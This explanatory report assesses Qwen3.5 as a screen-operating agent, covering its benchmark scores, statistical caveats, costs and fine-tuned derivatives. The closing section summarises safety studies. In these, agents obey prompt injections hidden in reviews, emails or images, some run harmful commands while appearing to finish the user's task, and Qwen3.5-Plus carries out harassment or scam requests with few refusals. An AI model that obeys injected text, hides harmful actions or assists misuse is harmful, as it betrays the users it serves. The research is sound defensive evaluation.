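*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,581 screenshots from 23 professional programs, such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, and from three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of a program took the screenshots, during their normal work where possible. They drew a box around one element and wrote an instruction for it, such as "delete file or folder". The model receives the screenshot and the instruction, and answers correctly if it gives a point inside the box.

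The average target covers 0.07% of the screen, or about 76 by 76 pixels on a screen of 3,840 by 2,160. If the software shrinks the screenshot as Alibaba's hosted service does by default, the target covers less area than two visual tokens. The best model that Li and colleagues tested scored 18.9%. They then had GPT-4o suggest likely regions of the screen and gave the same model cropped images of those regions, which raised its score to 48.1% without further training. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the size of the area to search. Alibaba does not state whether Qwen3.5 could crop or enlarge the screenshots.

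*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 whole tasks in a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux. The programs include the LibreOffice office suite, the Chrome browser and the image editor GIMP. In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in a block of an open spreadsheet with the value of the cell above it. When the agent stops, a program fetches the relevant files or settings from the machine and checks whether they are correct. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of under two minutes. The best model at the time completed 12.2%.

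OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version of the OSWorld benchmark. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent roughly two months on some 300 reported problems. Websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some checks rejected correct answers. For example, one task was to join two tables, but the instructions didn't cover their header rows, so the check has to accept every valid way of joining them. The team mostly changed the checks rather than the tasks, so that scores would stay roughly comparable. Testers may skip the eight tasks that need Google Drive, which leaves 361.

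XLANG Lab also began running other developers' agents itself and publishing the results as verified. Developers can still run OSWorld-Verified privately and report their own scores, as Alibaba did for Qwen3.5.

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a similar test for phones, with 116 tasks in 20 apps on a simulated Pixel 6. In one task, the agent has to create a note with a given name and text, then send the text to a given phone number. The note and the message each earn half the credit. Software generates the name, text and number at random, so an agent cannot pass by repeating what worked before. People completed 80.0% of the tasks, and the best of the first agents completed 30.6%.

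### Alibaba's scores

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 62.0 | 65.6 | 3.6 | 45.7 | – | 72.7 | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | 38.1 | 62.2 | 24.1 | 66.3 | 63.3 | – | 38.2 |
| AndroidWorld | 63.7 | 66.8 | 3.1 | – | – | – | – |

On OSWorld-Verified, Qwen3.5's score corresponds to completing about 225 of 361 tasks. That is 87 more than Qwen3-VL, 4 fewer than Kimi K2.5 and 15 fewer than Claude Opus 4.5. On AndroidWorld, the improvement is fewer than four tasks.

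Alibaba published no margins of error. If the tasks in a benchmark are a random sample of similar tasks, a 95% margin for a score p on n tasks is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For Qwen3.5, the formula gives margins of 5.0 points on OSWorld-Verified, 8.6 on AndroidWorld and 2.3 on ScreenSpot-Pro. It treats every task as an independent trial. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that this understates the uncertainty, because tasks in the same application tend to succeed or fail together. But all the models attempted the same tasks, which makes the differences between them somewhat more reliable than their separate margins imply.

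The improvement on computer tasks is far too large to be due to chance, but the improvement on phone tasks could easily be. Chance could also explain the small gaps between Qwen3.5 and both Kimi and Claude on OSWorld-Verified.

A model that is better at finding elements on a screen isn't always better at completing tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 is 20 points behind Qwen3.5 at finding elements on professional screens but 4 points ahead at completing computer tasks in OSWorld. Precise clicking may matter less in OSWorld because its screens are only 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and an agent can often use a keyboard shortcut instead of clicking a tiny icon.

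### Why computer tasks improved most

Alibaba has not explained why the score rose by 24 points on computers and by only 3 on phones. The explanations below are inferences, and none of the sources tests them for Qwen3.5.

The simplest explanation is that Qwen3-VL was further behind on computers than on phones. It scored 53% of the human score on OSWorld but 80% on AndroidWorld. For Qwen3.5, the figures are 86% and 84%, so its computer skills may have caught up with its phone skills. But human scores are not an upper limit, and later models have scored well above the human score on OSWorld-Verified.

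Qwen3-VL's 38.1 was also low for its own family. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 41.0 in Alibaba's tests. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's results, lists 41.6 for Qwen3-VL-Flash, a small hosted version, from an official run in October 2025. Qwen3.5 scored about 21 points higher than the best of these.

Better grounding probably explains little of this, since the ScreenSpot-Pro score barely changed. Planning, noticing failed actions and knowing the software are more likely causes, and Alibaba's extra reinforcement learning on agent tasks could have improved all three. But these skills should also help on phones, unless Alibaba trained the model mostly on desktop tasks.

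Skill with code would help mainly on computers, because an agent on a Linux desktop can open a terminal and type commands, while the phone tasks offer fewer such shortcuts. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.5 scored 52.5 on Terminal Bench 2, a test of command-line work, compared with 22.5 for the older text model Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

### How errors accumulate, and what recovery changes

A small improvement per step can also produce a large improvement over a whole task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 67% of the time and a 50-step task about 36%.

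By the same formula, raising the reliability of each step from 95.3% to 97.7% would raise success on 20-step tasks from 38% to 63%, which is almost exactly Qwen3.5's improvement on OSWorld-Verified. But phone tasks also take several steps, so this effect alone cannot explain why Qwen3.5 improved so little on them.

The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that can correct itself. Suppose the agent wants cell B14 but clicks B15. The next screenshot shows the wrong cell selected, and the agent can click again at the cost of one extra turn. If e is the chance of an error at each step and the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the success rate becomes

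(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

The table uses an error rate of 2%, as above.

| Steps | No errors repaired | 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 92% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% |

On long tasks, repairing errors can therefore matter more than avoiding them. But some errors cannot be repaired, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Others leave no visible trace, such as copying the wrong amount from a receipt.

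Repairs also use up steps, so the step limit affects the score. Yutori's copy of the official results includes several models that XLANG Lab ran with different limits:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.4 | – | 5.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20 points higher with 100 steps than with 15. A review by the research group Epoch AI found that most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten actions and only about 12% need more than 20, so much of the gain probably came from having room for detours and second attempts. Qwen2.5-VL gained almost nothing, which suggests that extra steps help only if a model can recognise a mistake and try something else.

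Errors are not independent, either. An agent that misunderstands the instruction will probably fail however well it clicks, and one that knows the program well may hardly ever fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's successor to the benchmark, uses an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit and completed 20.6% of the tasks. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed about one task in ten million.

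### Criticisms of the tests

Epoch AI found that many OSWorld tasks need little use of the screen. About 15% need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, an agent can fill blank cells in a spreadsheet with a short script that edits the file directly. A higher score may therefore reflect better programming rather than better use of a graphical interface.

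One could reply that a terminal is part of a computer, and that a user who wants a spreadsheet filled in doesn't care how the agent does it. The official results also show which agents can run code through a separate channel. But this doesn't fully separate agents that run code from those that don't, because Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for spreadsheets even without a code tool. The same objection hardly applies to ScreenSpot-Pro, where every answer is a location on the screen.

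**Ambiguous and faulty tasks.** One OSWorld instruction is to align the first textbox on each of three slides. It doesn't specify whether to move the box or the text inside it, and on two slides the first box belongs to a group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the task was impossible to interpret, while the other correctly guessed what was intended. Real users give vague instructions too, so guessing sensibly is useful, but it is a different skill from operating a program.

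Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which it considers normal for an AI benchmark. Some errors make a task too easy. In one task, a user wants to zoom out a little because the cells in a spreadsheet are too big, but the check accepts any reduction, even from 260% to an unreadable 10%. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites, and XLANG Lab changed about 10% of the instructions after the Verified release. Scores from different months may therefore come from slightly different tests.

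OSWorld always starts a given task from the same state, so an agent can score well by repeating memorised actions. D'Oro and colleagues at Meta recorded successful runs by an unnamed leading model and wrote a small program that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. The program scored 71.1% on OSWorld, compared with 70.6% for the model itself. On DigiWorld, a phone benchmark the team built with varying data, colours and starting screens, the model scored 45.7% and the program 6.9%.

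The program could beat the model because it stored a successful run for each task. If a model succeeds on a task in one attempt out of three, replaying that attempt succeeds nearly every time. A model trained on recordings of OSWorld tasks could benefit similarly. AndroidWorld offers some protection because its names, dates and texts change, though D'Oro and colleagues rate its variation as only partial.

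Memorisation of this kind could raise a computer score and leave a phone score almost unchanged, which is the pattern in Alibaba's results. There is no evidence that it happened with Qwen3.5, but outsiders cannot rule it out without access to the training data. D'Oro and colleagues write that OSWorld's tasks do test real abilities and that the fault is in the fixed starting states.

The software around a model can change its score by more than the gap between rival models. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 66.3 in Alibaba's table. In the official results, it scores 67.1 with UiPath's software and 76.3 with VLAA-GUI, which can also run code.

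GPT-5.2's score is much less certain. Alibaba's table lists it as 38.2, while Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page that collects published scores, lists it as 8.6, with no explanation for the difference. The low figure may come from a prompt or an action format that didn't suit the model. Neither number is good evidence that Qwen3.5 is better than GPT-5.2 at using a computer.

XLANG Lab addresses this problem by running agents itself under the same conditions, but most of its results come from a single run. When it ran an agent several times, the scores usually had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2 points.

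### Independent results and later scores

The official results that Yutori copied on 7 August 2026 have no entry for Qwen3.5, so its score of 62.2 is Alibaba's own measurement, with an unknown scaffold and step limit. The AndroidWorld and ScreenSpot-Pro scores also come from Alibaba. In the comparison with Kimi K2.5, only Kimi's score of 63.3 is verified, because XLANG Lab lists the same score with a limit of 100 steps.

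By August, 62.2 was no longer close to the best. Among models without an accessibility tree or a separate code tool, it would have ranked eleventh. These are some of the official scores, including the highest:

| Agent | Score on OSWorld-Verified | Date of result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Indeed's agent, with code | 90.2 | 25 July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | 1 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4 | 1 August 2026 |
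| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3 | 25 May 2026 |

At these levels, the benchmark no longer separates the leading agents well, and some of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks. XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June with 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original benchmark.

In one example, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an e-mail account, matches them with bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new e-mail arrives that changes what it should submit. It also has to notice an inconsistency in the records and ask the user about it.

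*OSWorld 2.0* does not include Qwen3.5, but its results for the later Qwen3.7-Plus are a reason not to read too much into the older test. With thinking mode off and a limit of 500 steps, Qwen3.7-Plus completed three of the 108 tasks (2.8%) and earned 21.5% of the partial credit. Qwen3.5 would probably have done no better.

The stronger models in the test failed by forgetting conditions in the instruction, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked the user, or stopping without checking the result. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code. Every model the team analysed spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. None of the models in the team's comparison by task length completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

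Scores have risen since then, but they are hard to compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows that, as of 3 September, the official board had not changed since 25 June, so later figures come from the developers. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a completion rate of 41.7% and a partial-credit score of 77.9% on a version of the benchmark from 8 August. That completion rate is about double June's best of 20.6%, but Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run, so the increase may partly reflect an easier test.

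## From February 2026: NVIDIA's tools, smaller models and agents built on the open weights

Open weights let other companies host a model, compress it or train it further. NVIDIA put Qwen3.5 on its own servers on 16 February, the day Alibaba released it. NVIDIA told developers in a post that the model can "understand and navigate user interfaces" better than earlier vision-language models could. The post includes no test of this claim, and its sample program has a blank text message and no screenshot. NVIDIA sells the GPUs that Qwen3.5 runs on, so it profits when people adopt the model. Still, Qwen3.5 did much better than Qwen3-VL on desktop tasks in Alibaba's own tests, which is consistent with NVIDIA's claim.

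### NVIDIA's tools

The simplest way to try Qwen3.5 through NVIDIA is a hosted endpoint, an internet address where a program sends requests and receives the model's answers. Access is free with registration, but the trial terms make it better suited to experiments than to a finished product.

For finished products, NVIDIA offers NIM, which packages the model in containers with the other software it needs. A company can run these containers on its own machines or in a cloud of its choice. This matters for screen agents because their screenshots may show private emails or customer records.

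NeMo Automodel, NVIDIA's fine-tuning library, works directly on weights in Hugging Face's format. Developers can use it to adjust all the parameters, but this takes far more memory than running the model. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 6.4 terabytes for Qwen3.5. That much memory requires six servers with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs each.

The cheaper option is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the model's matrices, LoRA replaces it with

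W + BA,

where B and A are two narrow matrices. One matrix in a Qwen3.5 expert has 4,096 by 1,024 numbers, or about 4.2 million. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction has only about 82,000 numbers, or 2% as many.

NVIDIA's example is a tutorial on fine-tuning Qwen3.5 on radiology images for medical visual question answering. The post shows that the tools support such a project, but not how much the model improves, because it gives no scores from before or after the training.

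### What the full model takes to run

Qwen's example commands and the setup in NVIDIA's model card both split the 807 gigabytes of weights across eight GPUs. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 320 for users' inputs. NVIDIA also lists the H100 as supported hardware, but eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 640 in total, which is too little to hold the uncompressed model.

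Compression shrinks the model by storing each parameter less precisely. Willison listed versions from Unsloth that range from 94 to 462 gigabytes. The largest would fit on eight H100s. The smallest, labelled "1-bit", averages about 1.9 bits per parameter. It could fit on a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, but such coarse rounding probably makes the model noticeably worse.

Most users will find it easier to pay for a hosted version. The table shows the estimated cost of a 50-step desktop task at $0.40 per million input tokens, the price The Decoder reported at launch in February 2026. The estimate assumes the scaffold keeps up to 20 screenshots and all the model's reasoning, as Qwen-CUA's does, and that the model writes 250 tokens per step. It also assumes output costs six times as much as input, as on Qwen's Beijing price list.

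| Item | Tokens over 50 steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| screenshots | 1.38 million | $0.55 |
| earlier reasoning, resent at each step | 0.31 million | $0.12 |
| instructions and list of actions (2,000 tokens per step) | 0.10 million | $0.04 |
| new output | 0.01 million | $0.03 |
| total | 1.80 million | $0.74 |

If the model completes 62% of such tasks and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each completed task costs about $1.20. Reusing earlier calculations for the unchanged part of the input would lower this cost, and longer reasoning would raise it.

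Running the model privately saves money only with steady use. If an eight-GPU server rents for $24 an hour, it would have to finish about 32 of these tasks an hour to match the hosted price, or one step every 2.2 seconds. If each step takes ten seconds, including the wait for the screen to change, the server has to work on about five tasks at once, day and night.

### Seven smaller models

Four of the seven smaller Qwen3.5 models have 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The three medium ones are 27B, which has no mixture of experts, and 35B-A3B and 122B-A10B, which have one. These are some of the medium models' scores from Qwen's model card, next to those of the 397-billion-parameter model:

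| | 397B-A17B | 122B-A10B | 35B-A3B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per token | 17 billion | 10 billion | 3 billion | 27 billion |
| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 794 GB | 244 GB | 70 GB | 54 GB |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding screen elements) | 65.6 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 62.2 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 66.8 | 66.4 | 71.1 | 64.2 |
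| LVBench (long videos) | 75.5 | 74.4 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| MLVU (short to long videos) | 86.7 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| SimpleVQA (facts about pictured things) | 67.1 | 61.7 | 58.3 | 56.0 |

Surprisingly, all three medium models beat the largest one on ScreenSpot-Pro. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba tested them differently. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, by another team at Alibaba, lists two scores for each model, one on the ordinary screenshot and one with a zoom-in step that gives a closer view of part of it. With zooming, 27B scores 70.3 and 35B-A3B scores 68.6, the same numbers as on Qwen's card. Without it, they score 68.4 and 64.5.

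Alibaba doesn't say whether the 397B model could zoom in. If it couldn't, its 65.6 should be compared with the two smaller models' scores without zooming. It falls between them, which would explain most of the puzzle. The remaining 2.8-point gap to the 27B model could be chance or a difference in training.

The 35B-A3B model's lead on AndroidWorld is also weak evidence, because it amounts to only five of 116 tasks. All three medium models trail the largest one by at least 4 points on desktop tasks, despite their higher grounding scores.

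In Alibaba's tests, model size affects scores least on video and most on factual knowledge, where the 27B model scores 11 points below the largest model. But Alibaba's video averages may obscure a larger difference. In the independent Video-MME-v2 test, extra frames helped the 397B model but not the 122B or 35B models.

A smaller model isn't always cheaper to run for each token. The 27B model uses all its parameters every time, so it does more arithmetic per token than the 397B model, which uses 17 billion. It also has 16 full-attention layers with four sets of keys and values each, so a full context window takes up

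16 × 4 × (256 + 256) × 2 × 262,144 ≈ 17 gigabytes,

about twice as much as in the 397B model. But its weights are so much smaller that weights and cache together need only about 71 gigabytes, which just fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Qwen's example commands use eight GPUs for this model too, but that is for speed and for serving several users. Dell lists a desktop computer, the Pro Max with GB10, among the machines that can run it.

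The 4-billion-parameter model is surprisingly good at pointing at things on a screen. It scores 59.1 on ScreenSpot-Pro without zooming, close to the 62.0 of the largest Qwen3-VL. But it completed only 27.1% of desktop tasks, 14.8% of browser tasks and 13.9% of phone tasks in tests reported by *CUA-Lite* (2026), which describes an open platform for training screen agents. The model ran with reasoning on and only one screenshot in its input. On longer tasks, small models seem to be limited more by poor planning and error recovery than by inaccurate clicking.

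### Screen agents trained from the weights

Several groups have trained Qwen3.5 models further to operate screens. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) announced two agents from a French AI company at the end of March. *CUA-Gym*, a project by the University of Hong Kong and the Qwen team, followed in May, and Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent in July. The table shows their scores on OSWorld-Verified:

| Agent | Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
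|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym | 397B-A17B | 62.2 | 72.6 | 10.4 |
| CUA-Gym | 35B-A3B | 54.5 | 62.1 | 7.6 |
| Holo3 | 122B-A10B | 58.0 | 78.9 | 20.9 |
| Holo3 | 35B-A3B | 54.5 | 77.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 27B | 56.2 | 79.5 | 23.3 |

Alibaba published the "before" scores, while each agent's developers reported the "after" scores, so some of the gain may come from a better scaffold or a higher step limit rather than from training.

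**CUA-Gym** gives the fullest account of the added training and is the only one of the three projects that started from the 397B model. The team first needed tasks with reliable automatic checks, and used two AI agents to write them. For a task such as adding up a column in a spreadsheet, one agent sets up two virtual computers, one with the task not yet done and one with it finished. The other agent writes a program to score the result. It sees the instruction and both computers, but not the setup scripts, because otherwise the program tends to check whether an agent followed the same procedure as the script rather than whether it completed the task. The two agents keep revising their work until the program can tell the finished computer from the unfinished one.

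The team first ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the tasks, kept 3,578 successful attempts and trained the Qwen3.5 models to imitate them. It then used reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks in more than 80 applications and simulated websites. For the 35B model, imitation alone lowered the score slightly, to about 53, so the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

Like Qwen-CUA, CUA-Gym has to correct for attempts by a slightly outdated version of the model. Qwen-CUA does this token by token, but CUA-Gym uses one ratio for the whole attempt:

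ρ = (P_new / P_old)^(1/L),

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities of the whole attempt under the current and older versions, and L is its length in tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the attempt as a whole has become about 21,000 times as likely, but ρ is only 1.01. Long attempts therefore don't get extreme values just because they are long. The team reports that this method is more stable for models with a mixture of experts.

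During training, the 35B model also began to issue several actions in one turn, such as opening a menu and choosing an item, although the team had not rewarded this directly. Its attempts became 33% to 45% shorter with no loss in performance. A similar reduction would cut much of the $0.74 estimated above, since most of that cost comes from sending screenshots at every step.

The gains carried over only weakly to WebArena, a browser benchmark whose websites were not used in training. The 397B model rose from 54.0 to 56.0 and the 35B model from 40.8 to 44.5. The team ran each of its largest experiments only once, so the 2-point gain in particular could be due to chance.

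**Holo3.** H Company names Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the base of its smaller Holo3 agent. The larger agent is almost certainly based on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because the sizes match and the announcement says Holo3 is based on Qwen3.5 models. H Company trained the agents with generated navigation examples, variations of those examples to prepare them for unexpected situations, and reinforcement learning. Coding agents also built simulated business websites for the training.

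Holo3 and CUA-Gym start from the same 35B model, but Holo3 scores almost 16 points higher. If the test conditions were similar, training matters far more than the choice between the 35B and 122B models, which are only one point apart after H Company's training. H Company does not say how much data it used, so outsiders cannot tell what made the difference.

H Company also tested Holo3 on 486 business tasks of its own. In one, the agent has to find equipment prices in a PDF, compare them with each employee's remaining budget and email everyone an approval or a rejection. Holo3 did better than its competitors on single-application tasks. This is some evidence that it learned more than OSWorld's tasks, though the company designed both the training websites and the test.

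Holo3 did less well on phone tasks. According to H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026), the 35B version of Holo3 scored 67% on AndroidWorld, slightly below the 71.1% that Alibaba reports for the model it came from. Holo3.1, released in June, raised this to 79.3%. H Company also released it in sizes of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters and in compressed versions of the 35B model. Two of the compressed versions scored only about 2 points lower on OSWorld than the uncompressed model. On a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA, compression and a faster scaffold cut the average step from 6.8 to 3.3 seconds. At that speed, a 50-step task would take a little under three minutes, and because the model runs locally, no screenshot would have to leave the user's network.

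The 35B version of Holo3 has the same permissive Apache 2.0 licence as Qwen3.5, but H Company limits the 122B version to non-commercial research. H Company now recommends Holo4, which it released in September in 27B and 35B versions. Several generations of Qwen models come in those sizes, so the sizes alone aren't enough to identify which one Holo4 started from.

Alibaba's **Qwen-UI-Agent** has the highest score in the table, 79.5 on OSWorld-Verified. But it can type commands as well as click, and it used commands in 92% of the tasks, so the score partly measures programming ability. ScreenSpot-Pro gives the cleanest evidence of better screen skills, because the same team tested both models and commands don't help there. Without zooming, the score rose from 68.4 to 76.6.

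The report's largest gain is on WebArena, from 41.5 to 73.6. This comparison is less reliable because the team corrected wrong reference answers and faulty scoring scripts before testing its own agent, while the Qwen3.5-27B score appears to come from an earlier publication.

For phones, the team trained the agent on more than 100 real devices as well as simulated ones. Real apps have pop-ups, expired logins and advertisements that simulations usually leave out. The agent completed 92.2% of the tasks on the team's own real-phone test, though an AI judge decided which attempts succeeded. The judge agreed with human experts on 92.8% of a sample of 666 attempts.

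There is little sign that specialised training made the agent worse at other tasks. It scores 72.4 on MMMU-Pro, compared with 73.5 for Qwen3.5-27B, and 86.5 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 86.0. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, it improved from 41.1 to 50.1.

Alibaba's Qwen-CUA, which may or may not descend from Qwen3.5, scores higher still on OSWorld-Verified, at 86.2 with mouse and keyboard only.

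### Narrower and cheaper projects

Two papers from October 2026 show how much small and medium models can gain from suitable training examples. One of them, *OS-Wizard*, trained Qwen3.5-27B on recorded attempts at tasks in specialised software. The model's success rate on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific programs, rose from 5.9% to 64.1%, above the 59.8% reported for people. The newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.0% without this training, so the examples raised the score more than three later versions of the general model did.

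On OSWorld, the same training raised the score only from 39.1% to 42.9%. The training apparently taught the model to use the scientific programs but helped little with ordinary office software. The starting score is 17 points below the 56.2% that Alibaba reports for this model on OSWorld-Verified, probably because the test version, scaffold or step limit differed.

*CUA-Lite* worked with a much smaller budget. The team recorded OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as it carried out tasks, then trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the recordings on a single server with eight A100 GPUs:

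| | Desktop | Browser | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning | 27.1 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| after training on actions only | 37.2 | 48.7 | 21.4 |
| after training on actions and reasoning | 44.8 | 60.0 | 26.8 |

Including GPT-5.5's reasoning in the recordings added 5 to 11 points, which supports the Qwen team's earlier decision to add written reasons to its records of screen use. Because the small model's architecture and size stayed the same, the gain also suggests that its main weakness was not knowing what to do next. The trained model still failed at more than half of the desktop tasks and almost three quarters of the phone tasks.

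## Errors and attacks when a model acts on a real screen

A benchmark such as OSWorld-Verified counts the tasks an agent completes, but an agent can complete a task and still do harm along the way. The harm can start in three places:

- The user may ask for something harmful, for instance that the agent find a former colleague's posts and leave an insult under each one. This is misuse.
- Text or images on the screen may carry instructions the user never gave, which is called prompt injection. In an example from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, a user wants to read reviews of a product's battery life, and one of the reviews tells the agent to tap "Add to Cart".
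- The agent may simply make a mistake. It might delete the wrong folder, or add unrequested items to a shopping cart, a case that *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes.

A good agent would refuse the first user. In the second case, it should ignore the review and continue the task. The third case involves nothing to refuse, so refusal training offers little protection.

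### Why screenshots expose a model to injected instructions

Qwen3.5 receives the user's goal as text tokens and the screenshot as visual tokens in one sequence. Markers show where the screenshot begins and ends, but nothing marks which visual tokens show the app's own buttons and which show a stranger's comment. Guo and colleagues argue that agents working from pixels therefore cannot reliably separate the two. The problem predates screen agents, and *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) traces it to early research on prompt injection, which found no structural boundary between a user's instructions and outside content in the same context window.

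An agent needs to follow some of the instructions on the screen to do its task, so it can't avoid injections by ignoring them all. In the earlier spreadsheet example, it had to answer a window about file formats that the user never mentioned. The model has to judge from context which text to act on. Training can improve that judgement, but it doesn't create a rule that the software enforces.

### What Alibaba's launch documents leave out

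When Alibaba announced that Qwen3.5 could operate phones and computers, it did not mention the safety of the model's actions. The longer post from Alibaba Cloud has scores for grounding and ordinary task success, but no results on harmful requests, injected instructions or accidental damage.

Qwen's model card has no section on safety or limitations. Qwen's sample program for organising the user's desktop has no confirmation step. NVIDIA's version of the card advises developers to test the model for their own use before deploying it. Alibaba may have run safety tests internally, but outsiders have to rely on tests run by others.

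### Prompt injection tests

The most direct evidence comes from *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested the 397-billion-parameter model on 142 tasks in 13 Android apps. The user's request is always harmless, but the researchers put an attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly place it, such as an email, a social media post, a web page or a calendar invitation. After each run, a program checks the phone's state, for instance whether it has sent an email to the attacker's address. An AI judge decides unclear cases, and it agreed with people on 92.1% of 76 such cases.

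Some agents never reached the injected text. The researchers excluded those runs from the attack success rate so that an agent would not look safe merely because it was incompetent.

| Model | Runs that reached the injected text | Attack carried out, fully or partly | Attack success rate | Attack resisted and task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 87 | 66.9% | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 | 124 | 64 | 51.6% | 58 |
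| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 58 | 49.2% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 57 | 47.5% | 53 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 47 | 44.3% | 54 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 36 | 40.4% | 42 |

Qwen3.5 followed the attacker in about half of the runs where it could have. With 124 runs, the margin of error is roughly 9 points, so its differences from Kimi and Claude could be due to chance. The last two models are specialised screen agents, and their lower rates may be partly because they are worse at carrying out tasks.

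Attacks worked better when the harmful action resembled ordinary work. Across most of the six agents, success rates were high for disclosing sensitive information, disrupting an app or its data, and writing false content. They were lowest when the injected text arrived in the output of a software tool instead of in an app. This may be because a separate channel helps a model treat text as data rather than as instructions, though the tasks in the two groups also differed.

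A more elaborate scaffold, with separate components for planning, checking actions and keeping notes, did not help. When Chen and colleagues reran Qwen3.5 with it, the model reached the injected text slightly more often, and the attack success rate was 52.3%.

Guo and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL models on 1,111 images made by altering screenshots from ten popular apps. In each test, the model received one image and a harmless goal and chose a single action. The attack counted as successful if the model chose the attacker's action, which happened in 28.9% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model, 25.0% for the 30-billion one and 23.0% for the 32-billion one. These rates aren't comparable with the 51.6% for Qwen3.5, because this test counted a single wrong action, not a completed attack, and the injected text was meant to tempt the model without openly commanding it.

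*AgentHijack* (2026) reports that agents built on the smaller Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, were also vulnerable to attacks placed in images. When attacks on the agents it tested succeeded, the agents opened a terminal and ran harmful commands, sometimes while still appearing to complete the user's task.

### Harmful requests

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what phone agents do when the user has bad intentions. Its 1,381 requests for 27 commercial apps include harassment, scams, fake reviews and purchases of dangerous or restricted goods. The requests use plain language and no tricks to get around refusals.

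Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version of the model, refused about 30 of the requests (2.2%) at the first step. GPT-5.4 refused 37.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 21.9%. An agent may also begin a task and refuse later, as GPT-5.4 often did on a real phone, so the researchers showed each model recorded screenshots from 144 of the tasks, one step at a time. Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.8% of these tasks and completed 53.5%, a higher completion rate than any of the commercial models had.

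The completion rate is probably an underestimate, because the model had to match the recorded action at every step and got no credit for other valid routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 39.6% of tasks under this rule and 86% of a 50-task subset on a real phone, where reviewers blocked the final harmful action. The researchers did not run Qwen3.5-Plus on a real phone.

Sun and colleagues based their definition of harm on Chinese laws and regulations. This is open to objection, because about 12% of the original cases concern content that is legal in many countries, such as flaunting wealth or arguing against marriage. But an agent that allowed all of those cases could still refuse most of the list, so the definition cannot explain a refusal rate as low as 2.2%.

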